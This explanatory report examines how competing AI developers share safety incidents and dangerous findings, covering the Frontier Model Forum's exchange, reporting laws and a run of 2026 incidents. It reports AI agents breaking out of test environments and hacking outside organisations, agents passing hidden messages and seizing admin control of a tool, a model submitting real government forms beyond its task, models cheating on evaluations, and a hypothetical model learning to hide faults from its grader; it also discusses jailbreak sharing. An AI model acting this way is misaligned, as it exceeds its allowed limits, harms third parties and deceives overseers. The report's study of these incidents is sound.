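# Sharing safety incidents and dangerous findings among competing AI developers

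## What AI developers could tell each other, and where a warning can stop

The companies that train the most capable AI models compete for the same customers but build their models in broadly similar ways. Each trains a very large neural network on text and images, then rewards it for good answers and finished tasks. A fault found in one company's model may therefore also exist in a rival's without the rival knowing. Airlines and nuclear operators have long learned from one another's accidents and close calls through established routines, but AI developers are only starting to do this. A group of leading companies agreed in March 2025 to exchange some safety information, and the European Union and several US states have passed laws that require reports of serious events. However, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation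 GovAI, found that the existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported or turn them into lessons for the whole industry.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta makes Muse. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also train their own models. These six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a congressional subcommittee as an industry-supported non-profit. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, and the chip maker Nvidia are not members, but both have signed the White House's voluntary safety accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek is not a member either. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall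 them after release.

METR, a non-profit, tests the models of several companies, and the British government's AI Security Institute does similar work. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on AI incidents jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models.

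### Three kinds of message

A developer could tell its rivals about a safety incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and submitted that instead. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with an unfinished visa application, and the department processed none of them. Nobody was hurt, but the episode counts as a safety incident because the model broke the limits of its task. If a network filter had blocked the submissions, it would have been a near miss.

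This is very useful to a rival that tests its own agents on copies of real websites. The rival can check the same day what its agents do when a copy fails to load, and whether they can reach the original. The story reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude. It is sensitive because it is embarrassing and carries legal risk. Those are good reasons to keep quiet, but they have little to do with trade secrets.

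A dangerous finding identifies a hazard before it has led to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a hazard as a condition of the system itself, which produces a near miss or a harm only when it meets an outside environment. A warning at this first stage gives a rival the most time to respond. For example, ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports OpenAI's statement about what its Astra model can do when it has suitable tools and access. Astra can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them, with no need for human direction along the way. A competitor close behind OpenAI now has reason to test for the same ability and to tighten its security before it finishes training. But competitors also learn from the finding how strong OpenAI's product is.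 An account of how the testers drew the ability out would be more useful to competitors, but it would also help an attacker.

Information about outside threats is the easiest to share. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that member companies have exchanged repositories of them. A recipient can test the prompts on its own model and fix the weaknesses they expose. The prompts reveal little about the sender's methods, and the blame falls on an attacker whom all the companies want to stop. They can still do damage in the wrong hands, so they are better exchanged privately. In these cases the AI system is the target, whereas in the visa case it was the source of the trouble. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that federal guidance draws the same distinction.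 The exchange of jailbreaks is therefore rather weak evidence that members would tell each other about their own models' misbehaviour.

### Four channels

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes between sharing, reporting and incident response, though people often use the first two terms interchangeably. The table follows these distinctions and adds open publication, since rivals read what a company publishes.

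| Channel | Timing | Direction | Purpose | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuing | Both ways, among many parties | Collective learning and prevention | Other developers, researchers, governments |
| Incident reporting | After a defined event, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority | Awareness and oversight | Regulators and oversight bodies |
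| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair | The developer's own teams, affected parties, sometimes contractors and agencies |
| Open publication | Whenever the publisher chooses | One way, to everyone | Public knowledge and scrutiny | Anyone, including rivals and attackers |

Only information sharing is intended for rival developers. An incident report goes to an authority and stops there unless the authority passes the lesson on, which this reference calls redistribution. GovAI notes that European rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The incident response in July included Hugging Face because it was the company under attack, and a competitor that the agents had not attacked had no role in it.

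Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical US industries and found that a single system is rarely designed both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account. The two aims conflict because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an office that can fine it for them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum has an interest in saying this because its members would bear such duties, but the record of other industries supports the view. The disagreement is sharper over near misses, which the Forum would generally leave to voluntary channels and GovAI would require companies to report.

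Publication falls outside the usual schemes, but it can still warn competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven reports on malicious use that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, all of which any competitor could read. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is about the best evidence available that news from one company can prompt others to look for similar incidents.

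Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, observed that the largest public database of AI incidents held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. It would not include a fault that a developer caught during training.

### The path of a warning

It takes six steps for a problem at one company to lead to a repair at another. Someone at the first company has to detect the problem, recognise that it is general, clear the warning for release and send it. At the second company, someone who can act on the warning has to read it and then do so.

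Suppose a developer called Alder trains a model to write software. After each program, the model writes a report listing the faults it has detected, and an automatic grader deducts one point per listed fault. Alder's engineers expect the model to learn to write programs with fewer faults. But leaving a fault out of the report avoids the deduction just as repairing it does, and takes less work, so the model learns to hide faults. Alder's competitor, Birch, uses a similar grader.

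At first the problem looks like success, because the number of reported faults falls each week. Alder will detect it only if somebody compares the reports with the programs. The law can discourage that kind of checking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a company has an incentive to assess less if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment.

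If an engineer at Alder does make the comparison, she will probably take what she finds for a mistake in Alder's own grader, correct it and move on, since she has never seen Birch's. Outside evaluators can spot patterns that are hard to see from inside one firm. METR, which tests models from several companies, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other evaluators deep access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator with that kind of access to both Alder and Birch might spot the common fault, if its contracts let it use what it learns from one client in its work for the other.

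Suppose instead that the engineer suspects a general problem and writes two pages about it. The note goes to Alder's lawyers, and it would be hard to classify under any scheme that separates safety knowledge from commercial secrets. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reward functions and training techniques only with governments, but sharing explanations of alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) with rival developers too. They concede that the two categories overlap. Alder's warning belongs to both, because nobody can explain the fault without describing the reward. The lawyers will also consider how the note would read in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of "loss of control". Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies largely decide for themselves how, when and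 what to report, so Alder can wait. Or it can approve one sentence saying that some reward designs may make a model's reports less accurate, which is true but too vague to help Birch.

If the note is kept in full, Alder still has to find somewhere to send it. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hiding software faults might count as deception, but the catastrophic risk would be hard to demonstrate, so Alder probably has no duty to report. The Forum's agreement covers weaknesses that compromise a model's safety or intended function, which seems broad enough to include this case, but the note would reach Birch only if both companies took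 part. Publishing the note would reach Birch even if it weren't a member, but would also reveal Alder's training method to everyone.

At Birch, the message goes to the security team, which mostly deals with jailbreaks and has forty other items to read that week. The people who design rewards work in another department and never see it. The Frontier Model Forum warns of both failures: low-value noise that burdens participants, and information that misses the people who need it because nobody is responsible for receiving it. A report to government can also go unaddressed if it ends up in a state agency with little authority to act on it.

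Even the right reader may not act on the warning. Birch's reward team would have to repeat Alder's comparison on its own model, and perhaps retrain the model, with a release three weeks away. If an intermediary has removed identifying details to protect Alder, the team may not be able to tell whether its grader resembles the faulty one. The Forum's rules let recipients use shared information only for safety and security, so the team could doubt whether it is allowed to fix the reward, since that would also improve the product. Alder may never find out what Birch did.

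The Frontier Model Forum reports that its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the sharing was implemented and used. The Forum has since published the categories of information covered and the permitted uses, but neither its February update nor its May brief describes a case in which one member's warning changed another member's model.

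If a warning had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the six steps, and the steps were independent, about 26 per cent of warnings would get through (0.8 to the sixth power). Making any single step perfect would raise that only to about 33 per cent. The figures are made up, and the steps are surely not independent, since a company that looks hard for faults is probably also readier to talk about them. Still, a proposal that repairs only one step is unlikely to let many more warnings through.

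### Four proposals and five disputes

The most modest proposal is to build on the voluntary exchange among leading developers that the Forum already runs, which mainly helps developers send warnings. An industry body that inspects its members would also help with the earlier step of detecting problems. The model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another. OpenAI has said it is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modeled on FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies reportedly hope to launch it by early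 2027 without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026).

Others would put a neutral steward between the companies, one that neither competes with them nor punishes them, so that lawyers have less to fear at the clearance step. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub inspired by US aviation's confidential reporting service. The remaining proposal would require developers to report to a regulator, which would pass the lessons on. GovAI would extend this requirement to near misses and to incidents during training and internal use, and would have someone check that companies had made the repairs they promised.

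Supporters of these schemes disagree with one another, and with sceptics, on five questions:

- Does competition law stand in the way? Current and former US antitrust officials doubt that safety cooperation needs a special exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, but some in the industry want more certainty.
- Do rivals have reason to warn each other at all, when each could read the others' warnings and send none? Kolt and colleagues would give information only to developers that contribute it.
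- Can a company be candid if regulators and plaintiffs can use its reports against it?
- Would warnings reach open-weight developers and companies outside the industry bodies? Researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that publicly available models can power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, Matias and Zhang report, so the danger is not confined to a few large firms.
- Would American and Chinese developers warn each other? Leaders of some 30 countries have signed a call for, among other things, shared reporting of serious safety incidents. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the leaders of the United States and China are not among them.

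## How news of the 2026 AI incidents reached other developers

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first to become public, although some of the others had happened earlier. A second group of cases occurred in tests run by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can attack computer systems. The incidents are the best test so far of whether rival developers warn each other, because the companies gave exact dates for many of the steps and problems at one supplier affected four competitors.

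OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own dates for the main events. The dates for Meta and Google come from Irregular and from press reports. One of these reports, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), places the Irregular incidents in May.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | How the news reached it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
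| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An internal alert, then a comparison of evidence with the victim | 21 July |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | Its own review, prompted by OpenAI's public statement | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Reportedly May | Late July, according to Irregular | The shared supplier | By 5 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Reportedly May | Late July, according to Irregular | The shared supplier | First week of August |
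| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July, according to Irregular | The shared supplier | 18 September, after a press report |

### The victim's warning to OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had given them. This was a control incident, meaning that the agents broke their operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker. When Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) raised the possibility of a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions, but not of a developer's own safety test.

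OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in one of its tests, but nobody connected this to the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had used, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

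The warning came from the victim, but the public notice alone was not enough. Each company held part of the evidence, and they had to compare specific credentials and server names to tell that they were investigating the same event. A bulletin without those details would probably have left OpenAI knowing no more than it did on 17 July.

The notice also included a complaint to AI developers in general. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI responded quickly, and by 21 July had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that helps security teams use its models for defence, though this helped only one customer.

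### Eight weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI published a day after it understood what its agents had done, but reaching that understanding took much longer. The technical report traces the first signs to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal tool. Around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to a security test whose agents were misusing the same tool, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the tool. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face attack began.

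OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the public statement. A better channel to competitors would have made little difference in that time, because the people who could have sent a warning apparently did not realize one was needed.

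On 6 July, OpenAI promptly told the maker of the internal tool about a security flaw that the agents had found. The software industry has a long-established routine for this, in which the finder tells the maker privately and gives it time to repair the flaw before publishing. The finder knows whom to tell because the maker's name is on the product. The incident also showed that the agents would work together to break into their own developer's systems for the sake of a test. This finding mattered to every company training similar agents, but it had no equally obvious recipient.

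### From OpenAI's statement to Anthropic's records

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. Almost immediately, on 23 July, its competitor Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic suspended all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the review.

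The incidents went back to April. In the worst of them, Claude accessed a company's database and several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, nor had the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July. The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months and came to light three days after a rival spoke up, which is strong evidence that a warning can be worth sending.

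The two companies had different problems. OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, while Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access when a setup mistake had left the test machines connected. OpenAI's warning was still useful because it described a symptom that Anthropic could search for in its records, whatever the cause. The invented developer Birch, by contrast, could do little with a vague sentence about reward design. Warnings about what agents visibly do may therefore be easier for other developers to use than warnings about how companies train them, and they reveal fewer secrets.

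Developers can only check for the problems they hear about. OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not mention that agents had been leaving one another messages. The technical report describing this in detail came out five weeks later, on 26 August. OpenAI posted updates and gave a conference talk in between, so some competitors may have heard sooner. Still, a developer that relied on the July statement would have known to check for unexpected internet access but not for agents communicating through shared tools.

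### One supplier and four competitors

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google, so the news could now reach three competitors privately. "All relevant labs were notified in late July," an Irregular representative said, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. If Irregular first heard of the problem from Anthropic, it must have told the other labs between 27 July and the end of the month. Anthropic published its account, which named Irregular, on 30 July, so any private warning came at most three days before the public one. The late-July date relies on Irregular's own account, which does not make clear whether each lab learned that its rivals had the same problem.

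Three companies heard from the same source at about the same time, so the differences in when they went public should come mainly from their own decisions. OpenAI had published a post by 5 August, when Willison (2026) linked to it in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in its own case that week. Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report and about seven weeks after Irregular says it passed on the news.

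Google made sure all three hacked companies knew about the incidents, according to a statement by Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. A spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But Google did not think the incidents warranted public disclosure, because they had caused the companies no harm, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains. Google also did not regard the incidents as misalignment, since Gemini had stopped by itself.

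The experiment is flawed because the cases were not equally serious. Anthropic had a lot to explain and published first. Google reported no harm, and may have thought that a fourth account of a known fault would add little. That is mostly right about the fault itself. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This protects all its customers, regardless of what they have said in public.

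Google's silence did more harm by depriving other developers of a useful comparison. Models from competing developers had faced nearly the same problem, a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, and they seem to have behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases after realising that it had broken into real services. According to Complex, however, the attempts ended once Gemini had confirmed its access, which would be much weaker evidence of restraint. The transcripts would probably show which account is right, and other developers could learn a lot from comparing both companies' transcripts.

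Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the episode reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the target was poorly protected and most frontier models could have exploited it easily. This is a reasonable point about skill, but it does not show which models stop when they realise that their target is real.

A shared supplier also has customers to protect. When The Record asked in August whether any other clients were affected, Irregular declined to say. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing its own account, although Google's confirmation came weeks later. Either Irregular did not count Google as relevant or its statement was wrong. Readers at the time would have counted three affected labs, when there were four. Irregular also sent its private warning only to the labs it worked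 for. Developers that used a different evaluator had to wait for Anthropic's post, even though they might have had the same weakness.

### Whether it was a single issue

Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern the same underlying issue, that the issue originated in a single test scenario, and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". The labs' own accounts all describe test machines with an internet connection that should not have been there, but they only partly support the claim of a single scenario. That claim fits OpenAI's case, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website. It roughly fits Google's three, since the other two breaches began when Gemini searched for the target company's name, and it fits one of Anthropic's three.

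It does not fit Anthropic's other two incidents. Anthropic writes that each of its incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The one with the malicious package had nothing to do with a company's name, and in the other, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, but that could refer to either the connection or the scenario. The dates do not quite match either, because Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, not May.

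In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The distinction affects what a warned company looks for. A customer that heard about one badly named target would check the records of that scenario, while one that heard about an open connection would check every test. Anthropic searched for any contact with the internet, because OpenAI's disclosure had suggested it, and found all three incidents. With only Irregular's description, it might well have found one and missed the package that ran on 15 systems.

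The incidents were also too rare to find by casual inspection. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A warning about what to search for is therefore very useful, but a slightly wrong description can make it much less so.

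Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the shared name: human error, a check that missed a little-known website, and the overlap that can arise when someone registers a new domain after the test is built. Each needs a different fix, and Irregular did not say which applied. It also did not give a total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other labs searched as widely as Anthropic.

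The British government's AI Security Institute had published a more useful account earlier in August, about an incident in its own tests. Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to real software developers. The institute named the models involved, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review. Another evaluator could compare these details with its own records.

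### Slow to notice or slow to speak

The time between an event and its publication includes the delay before the company notices and the delay while it decides what to say. These delays have different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately when the known dates make that possible.

Anthropic took up to three months to notice its incidents and six days to publish them. OpenAI took eight weeks from its first internal observation to understand the Hugging Face attack, then a day to publish. In both cases, nearly all the delay came before the company recognized what had happened. The delay was more evenly divided for Google's incident, which happened in May. Google apparently learned of it about two months later, and the public learned of it seven weeks after that.

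Other disclosures were slower still. OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, a community service that distributes software, in May, and Engadget described this as a recent revelation in September, about four months later. Anthropic's model began sending unfinished visa applications to the State Department in May as well, and Anthropic disclosed this in October. These dates don't show how long either company knew before it spoke, but they suggest that the one-day turnaround in July was unusual. Hugging Face had already published its notice and called in law enforcement and forensic specialists, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting.

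### The private channel between developers

All four developers could also have used the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange. OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic's account and Irregular's post do not mention the Forum, and Anthropic credits a public statement. The Forum may still have played a part, because its exchanges are confidential. Security staff at rival companies may also have called one another directly. Irregular, which is not a Forum member, later wrote that the industry needs clearer ways to coordinate across organisations, including a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as transcripts.

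A private exchange could have saved little time in July. OpenAI published a day after it made the connection, so a confidential message to Anthropic would have arrived at most a day sooner. Anthropic could have warned other members on 24 July, six days before its public post, but Irregular says it reached three of them within that week anyway.

The Forum could have made a bigger difference to what the companies told one another. OpenAI could have described the agents' messages to other developers in July, before it was ready to explain them to the public. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations Claude had attacked, but competitors might have been able to read them in confidence. Google could have shared a case it considered too minor to announce. Such sharing depends on whether companies will tell their rivals things they would not publish.

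## The case for a voluntary exchange among leading developers

A developer will share confidential information with its rivals only if it trusts them to keep it private. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 partly to create a channel they could trust. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's exchange has been running since March 2025, so outsiders can judge it by its record as well as its design.

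### A small group with a narrow agenda

The companies that train the most advanced models are usually the first to encounter the dangers of those models. They also employ many of the people who can build defences, so an exchange among them gets warnings to staff who can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum argues for a narrow agenda for the same reason. If members could raise any problem with any AI system, the exchange would fill up with material that few of them need. With a short list of subjects, each company can send staff who work on them, and those staff are more likely to keep taking part if most of what they hear is useful.

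Candour is harder to secure. According to the Forum, information-sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear that it will lead to a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. A company that reports under a legal duty will probably send what the law requires, in words its lawyers have approved. The same company might tell trusted peers about a worrying result before it knows what the result means. The Forum does not reject compulsory reporting, but it wants authorities to define reportable events precisely.

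The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The events of the following month support only part of this case. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most useful knowledge about what their agents had done. But Hugging Face and Irregular, which passed on crucial warnings, are not Forum members, so an exchange limited to the largest developers would have left them out.

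### The March 2025 agreement

To prepare its information-sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers, who settled what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes some early practice runs with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious use, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

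All six members signed. To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

The agreement covers three categories of information, all of which must be unique to frontier AI:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
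- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share the identity of a likely attacker, for instance, or the technical traces of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or "model autonomy".

A company that receives such information may use it for nine purposes, and each use must serve safety or security. It may improve its threat detection, safeguards, monitoring and incident response plans. It may also look for weaknesses in its own systems, evaluate its models, develop them more safely, do safety research and write internal safety guidance.

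The invented developer Birch could not be sure it was allowed to act on Alder's warning. The rule on model development lets a recipient create training examples to correct a known safety gap, so Birch could probably retrain its model. The published summary leaves unclear whether this is allowed when the repair also improves the product.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how they work. In February 2026 it was planning to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

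### What the members have exchanged

Besides jailbreaks, members have shared security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* of February 2026. They have also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data for "dual-use" requests in biology and cybersecurity, where the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. A private channel suits this work because a set of dangerous questions helps every developer test its safeguards, but publishing it would also help people who want to get around them.

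In November, the Frontier Model Forum published a more visible product. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a common way to rate jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the software industry's scale for rating security flaws.

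A shared scale could help an overloaded security team decide which warnings to open first, but only if different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Forum still has to test whether they do, and it is taking public comments until 21 December.

Members also share information about companies that copy their models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, which is often much cheaper than training from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial distillation when an outsider collects a model's answers on a large scale against the owner's terms of service. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect such attempts (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, carried by Hindustan Times). OpenAI confirmed that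 it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

There is a real safety argument for this exchange, and money is also at stake. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg.

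The exchange on copying shows that fierce competitors can cooperate when an outsider threatens all of them. It is much weaker evidence that they would warn each other about dangers that don't reduce their sales. It also tests the rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security, because blocking a copier also protects a company's revenue. Even here, the companies held back because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

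### Whether the agreement covers a model's own misbehaviour

In most of the 2026 incidents, models broke limits without any attacker involved. The table compares several kinds of knowledge, including some from those incidents, with the Forum's published categories.

| What a developer might know | Closest category | Fit with the published wording |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt defeats a model's safeguards | Vulnerabilities | Clear: jailbreaks are one of the Forum's examples |
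| Outsiders are trying to break into a model | Threats | Clear: this is the definition of the category |
| A new model can carry out cyberattacks | Capabilities of concern | Clear: this is one of the Forum's examples |
| A model hides faults from its developer | Vulnerabilities | Possible: it compromises the intended function, but the examples all involve attacks |
| Agents break out of a test environment | Capabilities of concern | Possible: the ability may count as autonomy, but the category does not mention events |
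| A supplier left test machines connected to the internet | None | Doubtful: an ordinary network fault is not unique to frontier AI |

The Forum lists "model autonomy" as a capability, meaning something a model can do. The category therefore doesn't cover incidents in which a model has deceived its developer or left its test environment, although it looks like the obvious place for them. Developers need to know about both capabilities and incidents. A report limited to capabilities would not show which models stop when they discover that their target is real.

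It is also unclear how much weight the Frontier Model Forum gives to autonomy. Its May 2026 brief includes autonomy among the capabilities of concern. Two days later, the Forum presented the same categories at a NIST workshop and gave only cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples. Slides have to be short, so the omission was probably not a change of policy.

The Forum defends the narrow scope as deliberate. It has also done some work on how models behave. Its *Publications* list includes a January 2026 brief on monitoring models' written reasoning and a June brief on the security of AI agents. But its own argument points towards a wider agreement. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses and runs a voluntary channel itself, yet none of its three categories mentions near misses. A fourth category, for incidents and near misses during training, testing and internal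 use, would fill the gap and still leave the agenda short. The Forum says it wants to refine the scheme over time.

### No duty to share and few figures

The agreement is voluntary. It "enables" signatories to share, but nothing the Forum has published obliges a member to send a warning. The public summaries include no deadline, minimum contribution or penalty for silence, so a member could apparently read everything without sending anything. The Forum would answer that members must show a clear intention to contribute when they join, and that forced contributions would be less candid. This is plausible, but it still leaves a company free to stay silent when speaking would be most awkward.

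Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens. The Frontier Model Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text. In June 2026 its page on the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed only three public updates: the announcement, the February update and the May brief. None includes the number of warnings sent or how long a warning took to reach the other members.

Meserole gives a partial reply in his testimony, where he says he wants channels to value "signal rather than volume". He is right that a count of messages would mean little, since a thousand minor jailbreaks may matter less than one serious fault. The Forum could publish more informative figures: how many of the six members had sent a warning in the past year, the typical time from discovery to circulation, and the share of warnings that led to a fix. None of these would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

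The Forum's structure makes independent confirmation harder to get. The six directors named in its annual report all work for member companies, four of them in policy or global affairs. Its operating revenue, which has to fund work on standards and research as well as the exchange, was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. A small secretariat may be enough if the members' own engineers do most of the work. The Forum's close ties to its members may also be part of why they trust it. But because those members govern the Forum, its reports that sharing has improved safety at their companies are not independent evidence.

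The summer's incidents were a chance to show what the exchange could do. On 10 September, almost two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Forum's publication list included no title about the incidents. GovAI points out that the public learned of such events only from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies their agents had breached and government evaluators. The Forum may have helped confidentially, but outsiders cannot confirm that it did.

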